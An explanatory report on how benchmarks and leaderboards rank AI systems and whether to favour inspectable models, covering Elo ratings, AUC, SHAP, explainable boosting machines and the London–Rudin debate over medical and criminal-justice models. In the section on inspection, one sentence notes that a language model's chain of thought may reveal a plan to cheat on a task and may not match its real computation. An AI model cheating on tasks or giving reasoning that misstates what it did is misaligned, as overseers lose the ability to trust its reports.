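# Ranking AI systems by benchmark score when the top scorers are hard to inspect

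## How benchmarks rank AI systems and what it means to inspect one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score. Developers cite these rankings when they release a system, and hospitals, banks and public agencies may consult them when they choose one.

Systems near the top of a leaderboard are often hard to examine. Some contain millions or billions of learned numbers that no person can read as a set of reasons. Others belong to companies that do not publish how their systems work. A person can follow every step of some simpler systems, but researchers disagree about whether those must score lower. In this report, inspectability means the extent to which a person can examine how a system reaches its outputs. A leaderboard that lists only scores does not show how inspectable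 each system is.

### From test data to a place in the list

Suppose a team wants its model for tabular data (rows and named columns, such as patient records or loan applications) ranked on a leaderboard. The organisers have collected several dozen tables, each with an outcome to predict. They give the model some rows from each table to learn from and score it only on its predictions for the rest, because a model that had merely memorised its training rows would predict those perfectly but fail on new ones.

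A model can score well on a single split by luck, especially on a small table. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a leaderboard for tabular models, therefore divides each table into three parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other two. It repeats this three times for most tables and ten times for those with fewer than 2,500 rows, then averages the 9 or 30 results for each table.

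The outcome determines the kind of score. Four are common:

- Accuracy is the share of cases for which the model's answer is right.
- AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher risk than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and confident mistakes cost the most.
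- Root mean squared error, for outcomes that are numbers, is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and truth.

Accuracy and AUC can disagree badly. If 5% of the patients in a table die, a model that predicts survival for everyone has an accuracy of 95% and an AUC of 0.5. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026), a later leaderboard of 142 tables, uses AUC for yes/no outcomes because AUC, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on the cut-off at which a predicted risk becomes a "yes".

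The organisers now have one score per table and need one place in a list. Averaging an AUC on one table with an error in dollars on another makes no sense, so many leaderboards convert scores into wins and losses: on each table, the model with the better score beats the other. The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns those results into ratings. The gap between two ratings predicts how often model A beats model B:

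expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

When the ratings are equal, A's expected win rate is 50%. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and A's expected win rate is 1/1.56, or 64%. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the win rate is 1/1.1, or 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so the organisers fix one model's rating at a round number. *TabArena* assigns 1,000 to a random forest with default settings, while *Beyond IID* assigns it to XGBoost, another tree-based method, so a rating of 1,300 on one list is not equivalent to 1,300 on the other. On some language-model leaderboards, visitors supply the results by typing a prompt, receiving two anonymous answers and picking the better one.

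This calculation counts a win by 0.001 the same as a win by 0.1. For example, suppose a benchmark compares two models on ten tables. On nine of them, model A has an AUC of 0.851 and model B has 0.850. On the tenth, A has 0.75 and B has 0.85. A wins nine of the ten matches, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points. Yet B has the higher average AUC (0.850 against 0.841), and a buyer whose data resembled the tenth table would do much worse with A.

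Some organisers publish a second figure for this reason. Erickson and colleagues introduced "improvability", the percentage by which a model's error would have to fall to match that of the best model on a table, averaged over tables. With error measured as 1 − AUC, model A above has an improvability of 4% and model B has 0.6%, so B now ranks first. However, improvability can favour specialists over consistent models. *Distance from the Best*, a tutorial for the ranking package evaluma, compares four toy models on six datasets. The model that comes second on every dataset ranks first by average accuracy and by Elo, but third by improvability, behind two specialists that each win three datasets and do very badly on the other three.

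Real rankings shift in the same way. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, lists an average win rate and a skill score, which measures how much lower a model's error is than a simple baseline's. FlowState beats TabPFN-TS on win rate, 73.3% to 69.7%, but loses to it on skill score, 39.9% to 41.5%. Win rates also change when somebody adds a model to the list, even if the existing models stay the same. When every model runs on every task, Elo gives the same order as win rates, so switching to Elo doesn't solve the problem.

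Organisers also have to decide how to handle missing or unusable results. Some models cannot run on large tables, so *TabArena* gives them the default random forest's score on those tables. *fev-bench* relies on developers to declare honestly whether their model trained on any part of a task's data. If it did, the organisers replace its result on that task with an older model's. The team's model is then listed on a web page with a rating and a 95% confidence interval.

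### What people mean by inspecting a system

Somebody who wants to know how the model works, and not only how well it scored, might ask for four rather different things.

The most demanding kind of inspection requires an interpretable model, one whose own form lets a person follow how inputs produce the output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretability has no all-purpose definition because what a reader can use differs by field. She describes a spectrum that runs from models in which a person can see how all the variables jointly determine the result to models with only a light constraint, for example that predicted risk must never fall as a certain input rises.

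A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), one of the two dominant methods, takes one case, makes many slightly altered copies, runs the opaque model on all of them and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The user sees the formula's coefficients, which describe the model's behaviour near that one case and may be wrong further away.

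SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 10%, and for one patient it is 20%. Knowing only the patient's age would move the prediction to 14%, and knowing only the heart rate would move it to 12%. Age therefore adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, an average of 6. Heart rate adds 2 or 6, an average of 4. The two shares sum to the 10-point difference from the average risk. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order, or approximates that average. The shares always add up, but they do not show the model's steps in computing its answer.

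Inspecting a language model often means reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Anyone can do this without special tools, and a reader may catch a wrong assumption or a plan to cheat on a task. But the text is itself an output of the model, so researchers have to test whether it matches the computation behind the answer.

Finally, inspection can mean access to the weights (the learned numbers that make up a neural network) and to documentation of the training data, the tests and the known failures. An outsider with this access can run the model privately, probe it and alter it, but may still be unable to read how it works.

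Rudin says a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Publishing a model removes the secrecy but not the complexity, so a neural network whose weights anyone can download is still opaque in her sense. A ten-line formula that a company refuses to disclose is opaque too. Her example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again.

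### One patient, three models

Interpretable models differ a good deal from one another, as the following example with an invented patient and made-up numbers shows. The patient is 78, has just arrived in hospital with an infection, breathes 24 times a minute and has a systolic blood pressure of 105. She has chronic kidney disease and is not confused. The hospital wants to estimate her risk of dying within 30 days.

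A points score has a handful of yes/no items, each worth a whole number of points. Statisticians often get the points by rounding the coefficients of a regression, though newer methods search directly for the whole numbers that fit best. This score gives 2 points for age 75 or over, 1 for a breathing rate of 22 or more, 2 for systolic pressure below 100, 2 for confusion and 1 for kidney disease. A nurse adds them up and reads the risk off a printed card, which gives 12% for 4 or 5 points and 30% for 6 or more.

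An explainable boosting machine (EBM) has one curve per input instead of the yes/no items, plus some terms for pairs of inputs. The model adds the values from the curves and the pair terms. For a yes/no outcome, the sum is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−sum)).

| Input | Patient | Points score | EBM, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 0 | −3.0 |
| Age | 78 | 2 | +0.7 |
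| Breathing rate | 24 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Systolic pressure | 105 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Confusion | no | 0 | −0.2 |
| Kidney disease | yes | 1 | +0.2 |
| Age and pressure together | | none | +0.1 |
| Total | | 4 of 8 | −1.5 |
| Risk | | 12% | 18% |

The row for blood pressure shows most of the difference between the two. A reading of 105 is just on the safe side of the points score's cut-off, so it adds no points. The EBM's curve has no single cut-off, so a slightly low reading still adds to its total.

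The third model is a boosted ensemble of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes/no questions about the inputs that ends in a number. Boosting builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones and adding a small fraction of its output to the running total. Each path through a tree has up to six questions, which can involve any mix of inputs, so the effect of blood pressure in one tree may depend on age, breathing rate and kidney disease at once. Our patient gets one number from each tree. The 500 numbers sum to +1.7, which with the same starting value of −3.0 gives −1.3, or a risk of 21%. The whole model is open to inspection, but a doctor who wanted the reason for the 21% would have to follow 500 paths with up to 3,000 answers in total.

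An EBM also consists of many small trees, but it stays readable because of a restriction on how the algorithm builds them. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the developers' documentation, describes an algorithm that trains on one input at a time. It fits a small tree to the current errors using only age, adds a small fraction of the result, does the same with breathing rate and each of the other inputs, and then repeats the cycle. Because each step is so small, the order of the inputs hardly matters. In the R version, CRAN's *Package {ebm}*, the default learning rate (the fraction added at each step) is 0.04, and the software sorts the values of each input into at most 1,024 bins. No tree in this stage mixes inputs, so all the trees for age are combined at the end into a single table with one number per bin, which can be plotted as the age curve.

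The method adds pairs of inputs after fitting the single curves. According to teaching slides by one of its developers (Caruana, 2020), it freezes the curves, computes what they leave unexplained, ranks all possible pairs by how well they account for it, and adds as many as the user chooses. The limit matters because 30 inputs already make 435 pairs.

With the finished EBM, a doctor can sort one patient's contributions and see that age weighed most. To check the model as a whole, she can look at whether the shape of each curve makes medical sense. If she wants to know what a pressure of 95 would have meant for this patient, the points score gives 6 points and 30%, and she can read the EBM's answer from the pressure curve and the plot for age and pressure. She can also rerun the ensemble with that pressure, but she would learn little about the next patient.

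She can read how the model works, but not how the disease works. A model can also be too large to understand as a whole. Rudin cites the old finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and an EBM with 200 curves far exceeds that, even though each curve is easy to read.

The three risks, 12%, 18% and 21%, do not show which model is best. To find out, the hospital would need to compare the models on held-out patients using one of the scores above.

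### Breiman's two cultures

The classic statement that accuracy and interpretability conflict comes from Leo Breiman's essay "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, divided statisticians into those who assume a simple model of how nature produced the data and those who treat nature's mechanism as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts. He put 98% of statisticians in the first group and sided with the other 2%.

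Breiman argued partly by giving grades. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials. One branch singled out "District N", and as Breiman was leaving, he heard a judge say he had always known District N was dragging its feet. Random forests, which grow many trees with some randomness in each and combine their predictions by vote, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

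In a comparison on ten datasets, the forest made fewer errors on all of them. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on letter recognition and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. Breiman concluded that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict" and that it was soundest to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

Breiman compared forests with CART, a decision tree method he had helped to invent. CART picks its questions by rules of thumb and does not search for the best tree overall. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that he judged all decision trees by CART's performance, and that his idea of a simple model left out additive models such as the EBM. She also expects complex models to win clearly only on problems where the inputs settle the answer, such as recognising a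 chair in a photograph, and not on noisy problems, where the inputs leave much open. The letters and diabetes results fit that distinction, but two datasets are weak evidence for it.

In the same essay, Breiman pointed out that 30 variables allow about 140,000 different five-variable regressions, and that many of them usually have an error within 1% of the best while differing on which variables matter. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories, and took it as a warning against relying on any one readable model to show which variables matter. Rudin builds her case on the same observation, since among so many good models some are likely to be simple.

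This dispute has led to three views on how to rank AI systems. The first, closest to Breiman's advice, is to rank them on measured performance alone. The second, Rudin's, is to require interpretable models where the stakes are high. The third is to rank them on both score and inspectability.

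## The case for ranking on measured performance alone

On the first of these views, a system should be ranked only by how well it does its job, with no extra credit for being easy to inspect. Defenders of the view argue that if understanding a model prevents mistakes, that benefit already shows in the count of mistakes. If it prevents none, a buyer who picks a more readable model over a more accurate one accepts extra mistakes in exchange for readability. In a hospital those mistakes are missed tumours and needless biopsies, and much of the argument comes from medical ethics.

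### London's argument from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known statement of this view in "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (*Hastings Center Report*, 2019). He begins with why people want explanations from experts. The ideal of an expert who can explain her work goes back to Aristotle, and structural engineers still meet it. An engineer knows which forces act on a bridge, can calculate how a design will behave under load, and can tell a client why it will stand. Her explanation is good evidence because the causal knowledge behind it is nearly complete.

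Medicine has much less of that knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. The cardiologist Eric Topol gives another example, electroconvulsive therapy, which is highly effective against severe depression though nobody knows why. Doctors rely on these treatments because patients who received them improved.

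London then argues that causal theories in medicine have often been wrong, and that patients suffered when doctors trusted them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed the theory to be false. Another plausible theory led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, which also failed. Researchers stopped one large trial of beta-carotene and vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer early because those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London concludes that rigorous test results are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them.

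Doctors' judgement is also hard to inspect. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient older or sicker than the people in the trials draws on associations she may be unable to state, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones she acted on. Requiring models to be readable would therefore hold software to a standard that medical practice does not meet. Software also has an advantage, because researchers can measure its accuracy on thousands of cases and improve it step by step.

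London then questions what readability would add, using a case his opponents often cite. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the prediction was right for patients who get the usual care, which is all the records could show, and wrong only for patients who don't. Reading the model reveals the association between asthma and survival but not its cause, and he warns that people may act on a plausible-looking association as if it were causal.

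He recommends that regulators limit each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and not insist that anyone be able to interpret it. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when there is no assurance that they bring some offsetting benefit.

The argument in London's essay applies only in fields where causal knowledge is incomplete, so it doesn't justify a bridge engineer's relying on an unexplained model. It also applies only when the best opaque model scores higher than the best interpretable one.

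### Trust from a track record

Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon, extended the case beyond medicine in "In Defense of the Black Box" (*Science*, 2019). Most of the colleagues she asked in an informal survey said they avoided methods such as deep learning mainly because they did not know how to interpret the results. Holm thinks an opaque model is still worth using in three situations.

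The first case is when a wrong answer costs little compared with the value of a right one. Suppose a system is right with probability p, a right answer is worth B and a wrong one costs C. The system is worth using when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, whatever its inner workings. If an online advertisement earns $5 when it works and wastes one cent when it doesn't, it is worth showing even if it works only once in 400 times.

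Holm's second situation is when the opaque model gives the best results available, even if errors have serious consequences. She cites systems that help radiologists detect cancers, and she expects self-driving cars to eventually become safer than human drivers. The third is when a model's output prompts new research. A network trained on photographs of the retina could tell men from women, which no specialist had known was possible, and scientists then asked how male and female retinas differ.

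She warns that the first two assume a user who can calculate the costs and say what the best result would be. If the model is biased or brittle, the true p and C can also differ greatly from the estimates. She adds that opaque models cannot provide causes or understanding.

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma offer a theory of knowledge that supports the same position in "Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?" (2021). They call it computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing a computer's output if the process behind it reliably gives correct outputs, whether or not she can follow its steps. Evidence of reliability can come from checks of the software against known results, tests of whether small changes upset the output, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge of the field. People trust thermometers for much the same reasons. However, Durán and Jongsma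 do not think that a reliable prediction settles what a doctor should do. A doctor with a trustworthy estimate that a patient will probably die within a month still has to deliberate about whether to operate.

Philosophers have a standing objection to theories of this kind, called the generality problem, which is that a process is reliable only relative to some range of cases. A model that is right for 95% of all patients might be right for 70% of those with a rare condition. A patient with that condition should presumably go by the second figure, but a track record includes it only if somebody has counted those patients separately.

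In "Against Interpretability" (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical feature provides it. She also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, and should pursue that goal directly. A bank worried about discrimination, for example, can compare its model's decisions and errors across groups of applicants without inspecting the model. Her first argument has less force against specific proposals, such as requiring "a points score with at most eight items", which is precise enough to put in a regulation even if "interpretable" is not.

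The data scientist Cathy O'Neil makes a similar argument about audits in *black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She considers explanations of algorithms almost always nonsense and advises auditors to test whether an algorithm harms the people it affects. She grants that such tests do little to help repair a faulty system, but says repair is an engineer's job and that an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest.

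Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues object more narrowly to post-hoc explanations in health care. According to the trade publication HealthExec, they point out that the opaque model still makes the decisions after someone adds an explanation. Rudin, who wants interpretable models, rejects post-hoc explanations for much the same reason. Both sides consider these explanations a poor substitute for a readable model, but they disagree about whether anyone needs a readable model.

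### Hinton's surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put this view as a question on Twitter on 20 February 2020. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay last edited in 2022, quotes the post in full. Hinton asked readers to imagine that they have cancer and must choose between an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. If it were, ten fewer patients in every hundred would be cured.

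The researcher Kate Crawford replied that it matters who the patient is, because the AI might have learned mostly from white men and do worse for women and Black people. In an invented example, 80 of 100 patients belong to a group that was common in the training data and 20 do not. The AI cures 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, or 76 + 14 = 90 patients. The human surgeon cures 80% of each group. The AI cures more patients overall, but every patient in the smaller group should choose the human. If the hospital sends each group to the surgeon who does better with it, 76 + 16 = 92 patients are cured, more than either surgeon would cure alone.

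*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* draws roughly this lesson, and adds that the human figure is an average over many surgical teams, some of which may beat 90%. The hospital can find the better policy without looking inside the AI, by counting cures separately for each group, so Crawford's objection applies more to crude averages than to measurement. But the hospital must first think to compare those two groups. If the AI fails on some unusual combination of tumour position and earlier treatment, many patients may be harmed before anyone finds the failure in the outcomes. Somebody who could read the model might notice it sooner, though whether people do notice such failures by reading models is an empirical question.

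A different objection is that doctors owe patients more than a cure. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts that the comparison with drugs seems to justify relying on an AI that works, but argues that medicine is also a relationship between persons, in which patients ask why and deserve an answer. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* concedes that the human brain is a black box too, but notes that a patient can question a human doctor about a decision. The objection is strongest in disputes over whether to stop treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 paper, observes that a lack of openness often contributes to these disputes, which makes an opaque prediction a poor way to resolve them, though it allows that greater accuracy might compensate. Hinton's question leaves these considerations out because it gives only cure rates. Most cancer patients would probably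 still take the extra ten points, but if the gap were one point, they might well prefer a doctor who can answer their questions.

### The clinical version: run a trial

Doctors use randomised trials to decide whether to adopt treatments they cannot explain. In these trials, chance decides which patients receive the treatment, so a later difference in outcomes between the groups is probably due to it. *OASIS +* (EL-Manzalawy, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) proposes the same test for predictive models. Researchers would randomise patients so that staff see the model's prediction for some and not for others. If the first group does better, hospitals should adopt the model, whether or not it is transparent. The paper's precedent is beta blockers, which prolong life in some patients with heart failure although nobody understands exactly how.

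The model in their own study shows how far a good score is from such a trial. OASIS is a points score for intensive care, based on ten facts about the patient, such as age, heart rate and urine output. The probability of dying in hospital for a total of x points is

1 / (1 + e^(−(0.1275x − 6.1746)))

In the training data, the median survivor had 30 points, a 9% risk of death, and the median patient who died had 39 points, a 23% risk. EL-Manzalawy and colleagues replaced the sum with 200 decision trees that use the same ten facts. On 9,566 patients held back from training, the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

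At the reported cut-off, the new model flags 78% of the patients who died and wrongly flags 28% of those who survived. With 1,006 deaths and 8,560 survivors, that means about 785 correct flags and 2,400 false ones, so about three out of four flagged patients lived. Whether the flags would save anyone depends on what staff do with them, whether anything can still help the 785, and how much attention the 2,400 false flags divert from other patients on the ward. An AUC measures none of these things. The study was also retrospective, and the training and test patients came from the same hospital, as its authors acknowledge.

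Trials of this sort are expensive when the expected benefit is small, because they need more patients. Under the usual conventions (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a trial of Hinton's surgeon would need about 200 patients in each group. A trial to show that a prediction model lowers hospital deaths from 10% to 9% would need about 13,500 in each.

Some clinicians have restated the position since. *The AI-enhanced surgeon* (2025), in the *International Journal of Surgery*, argues that surgeons who take advice from AI during an operation need to know that the tool works as promised, but not necessarily how its algorithm works. It predicts that courts will treat the use of such tools as part of the legal standard of care if they clearly benefit patients. In *Building a house without foundations*, an interview study across 24 countries, one intensive-care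 doctor would accept an unexplained system given evidence that it works. Another compared it to the monitors anaesthetists already use, which run patented algorithms and show only a number. A third thought that everybody would be happy until the black box stopped working or somebody used it for a purpose it was not built for. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

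### Where the comparison with drugs is weakest

An approval trial gives a drug to patients and records what happens to them. A benchmark usually scores predictions about past cases, where the predictions can't change anyone's care, so it can't show whether they help. Aspirin is also the same molecule in every packet, while developers retrain and replace models, sometimes under the same name, so the version tested in a two-year trial may no longer be in use when the trial ends.

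Populations also change, and London's own account of the asthma case weakens the analogy with drugs. He says the model was right about asthmatics who received the usual care. If the hospital stopped sending them to intensive care, the same model would predict low risk for patients in great danger. A drug's effect can also vary between groups of patients, but it seldom depends so directly on how a hospital treated earlier patients.

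London's reply is to demand better validation, and most of it is already in his essay. He wants developers to name the uses for which they have tested a system, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats, and to discourage other uses. They should test the system on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings and look for the conditions in which it fails. Before deployment, a prospective trial should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and audits should continue afterwards. This answers the objection in principle, but the view then takes much more work to follow. It also suits general-purpose language models poorly, because people use them for more purposes than anyone could list on a label.

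Some people sympathetic to opaque models would ask for less than a randomised trial. A University of Toronto article on papers by Hinton and the physician David Naylor includes the opinion that most of these technologies resemble diagnostic tests or predictive indices and cannot reasonably undergo the same testing as drugs, although developers must validate them and assess their impact. That standard still requires more than a benchmark score.

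London, Holm, Durán and Jongsma, and EL-Manzalawy and colleagues argue that performance should decide which system to use, but they don't argue that the leaderboard score should. A hospital that follows them could choose a model with an AUC of 0.77 over one with 0.83 if a trial showed that fewer patients die when doctors use the lower-scoring model. Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows how easily people can confuse the two claims. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. A benchmark can score how well a system reads scans, but that is only part of a radiologist's job. According to The Decoder, Hinton now says that he focused too narrowly on image analysis, and that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

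For some tasks, a benchmark measures almost exactly what the user wants. Holm's examples include image segmentation, in which software outlines the objects in a picture of a material's internal structure. Graduate students otherwise spend many hours doing this by hand. The laboratory wants correctly labelled pixels, which a benchmark can count. If the test images resemble the laboratory's own, it can reasonably choose the top-scoring model.

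## The case for requiring interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to opaque models that help decide who gets bail, a loan or a medical treatment. She set out her argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. She accepts opaque software for jobs such as outlining objects in an image, where nobody needs a reason for the result.

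Rudin argues from three premises: a post-hoc explanation cannot fully match the model it explains, opacity hides errors, and an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists. The last matters most to her dispute with London, who objected that patients would lose accuracy if models had to be interpretable. They would lose none if there is no accuracy gap, which is the difference in score between the best opaque model and the best interpretable model on the same task.

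### Unfaithful explanations and hidden errors

Rudin concludes that any explanation simpler than the opaque model it describes must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be the same model in readable form, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a defendant cannot tell whether her case is one of them.

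An explanation can also match the model's answers and still give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use. Race helped the formula reproduce the scores, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, and that COMPAS does not seem to be linear. A linear formula could therefore pick up race even if COMPAS never uses it. The owner keeps the model secret, so outsiders can't check whether it does.

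Her argument proves that an explanation cannot be perfect, but one that is right in 99% of cases might still help a loan officer notice a mistake. Only experiments with users can show whether it does.

Rudin cites evidence from several fields that opacity hides errors. One example is COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each defendant, all entered by hand. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, 73% of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). With a three-input model, only 3% would. Each error in the smaller model would be more likely to change the result, but the defendant's lawyer could recompute it in a few seconds. Rudin adds that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and that many judges may not know this. Judges who don't know can't sensibly adjust the score to account for it.

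During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used air-quality predictions from a company called BreezoMeter, which rated the air as good while other models rated it dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Rudin says the public will never find out what went wrong, because the model is secret. People noticed the failure by comparing the predictions with actual conditions, as London would recommend, but inspecting the model would have helped to find the cause.

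Interpretable models can also help people improve the data behind them. In 2007, Rudin began working on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using dispatchers' typed notes and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, no algorithm beat the others by more than about 1%. But power engineers could read the team's logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem, which improved the predictions significantly. Benchmark scores don't measure this benefit because a benchmark's data is fixed in advance. However, this is one team's account of its own project, and nobody repeated the project with an opaque model.

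### A conditional ban

Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. Companies would have to look for an interpretable model first, and selling an opaque one when an equally accurate transparent one exists could count as false advertising. She suggests replacing the income from secret models by paying developers a lump sum and releasing their models to the public. She admits that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

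The rule permits an opaque model when it is more accurate, so patients and defendants don't have to accept extra mistakes in exchange for readability. London's charge of "lethal prejudice" therefore doesn't apply to it. He and Rudin would still disagree about how much a simple model helps the people who read it, but a hospital could follow both of them whenever the two kinds of model score the same.

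Enforcement would be harder, because a regulator would have to decide which models count as interpretable, how close two scores must be to count as equal, and how long a company must search before it may say that no good interpretable model exists. A failed search doesn't prove that there is none. Rudin therefore offers a weaker version, in which anyone who introduces an opaque model must also report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even that would go further than the European Union's data protection law, which, as she reads it, requires only an explanation of some automated decisions and leaves unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

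### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the US credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest with Google and several universities. Entrants had to predict which borrowers would default, using 23 columns of data on their credit histories. The organisers told them to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won the contest's FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin and Joanna Radin used the contest to question the need for black box models in their 2019 essay, "Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?"

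The team's two-layer model sorts the inputs into topics, such as late payments, and scores each topic with a small additive model. Another small model then combines the topic scores. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares it with six other models over ten test samples. The ± figures show how much the results varied between samples.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
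|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% ± 2.0 | 0.806 ± 0.025 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 | 0.801 ± 0.028 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% ± 2.3 | 0.799 ± 0.022 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 | 0.789 ± 0.028 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 0.792 ± 0.026 |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 72.0% ± 2.9 | 0.795 ± 0.027 |
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 | 0.757 ± 0.017 |

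The random forest, which Breiman graded A+ for prediction, came last. The additive model came first, with 738 correct predictions per 1,000 borrowers against 727 for the best opaque model. That lead is smaller than the variation between samples, so the table isn't evidence that either model is more accurate. Rudin and colleagues also found a decision tree with seven leaves (end points) that reaches about 72%, and an additive model with 11 inputs that reaches 72.3%. Their software took 8.1 seconds for the tree and 3.15 seconds for the additive model.

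Bruce Hoadley, who designed scorecards at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had reported a similar result in credit scoring in 2001, in a comment on Breiman's essay. Rudin quotes Hoadley's finding that every scorecard with 27 to 36 borrower characteristics did equally well on test data, and that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm.

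Rudin and her colleagues regard the contest data as a demanding test, because the borrowers seem to come from a group at high risk of default and the organisers did not expect an interpretable model to do well. But the data may also have suited simple models. The 23 columns were already meaningful summaries of a credit history, which left less for a neural network to discover. Even the best model misclassified a quarter of the borrowers, which suggests that much of the outcome was unpredictable from these inputs. Under Rudin's own theory, a simple model should do as well as a complex one in that situation.

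### COMPAS against three rules

Rudin's other main example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

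An algorithm called CORELS (certifiably optimal rule lists) produced this list from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out whole families of lists that cannot contain the best one. In under a minute, it found the best list for Broward County and proved that it was the best.

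According to Rudin, the three rules and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data, though her essay gives no percentages. The rules use age, sex and prior offences, while COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. The rules are also easy to criticise. They predict arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, but not for a 40-year-old with three prior offences. A lawyer can see this at once and ask a judge whether it is acceptable.

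The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about the accuracy gap than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys, without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Matching its accuracy with three rules shows that courts don't need to buy a secret formula, but it doesn't show that three rules can match the best opaque model someone could train. To compare interpretable and opaque models more generally, Rudin relies on other recidivism studies, in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods were about equally accurate.

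### Why a simple model may exist

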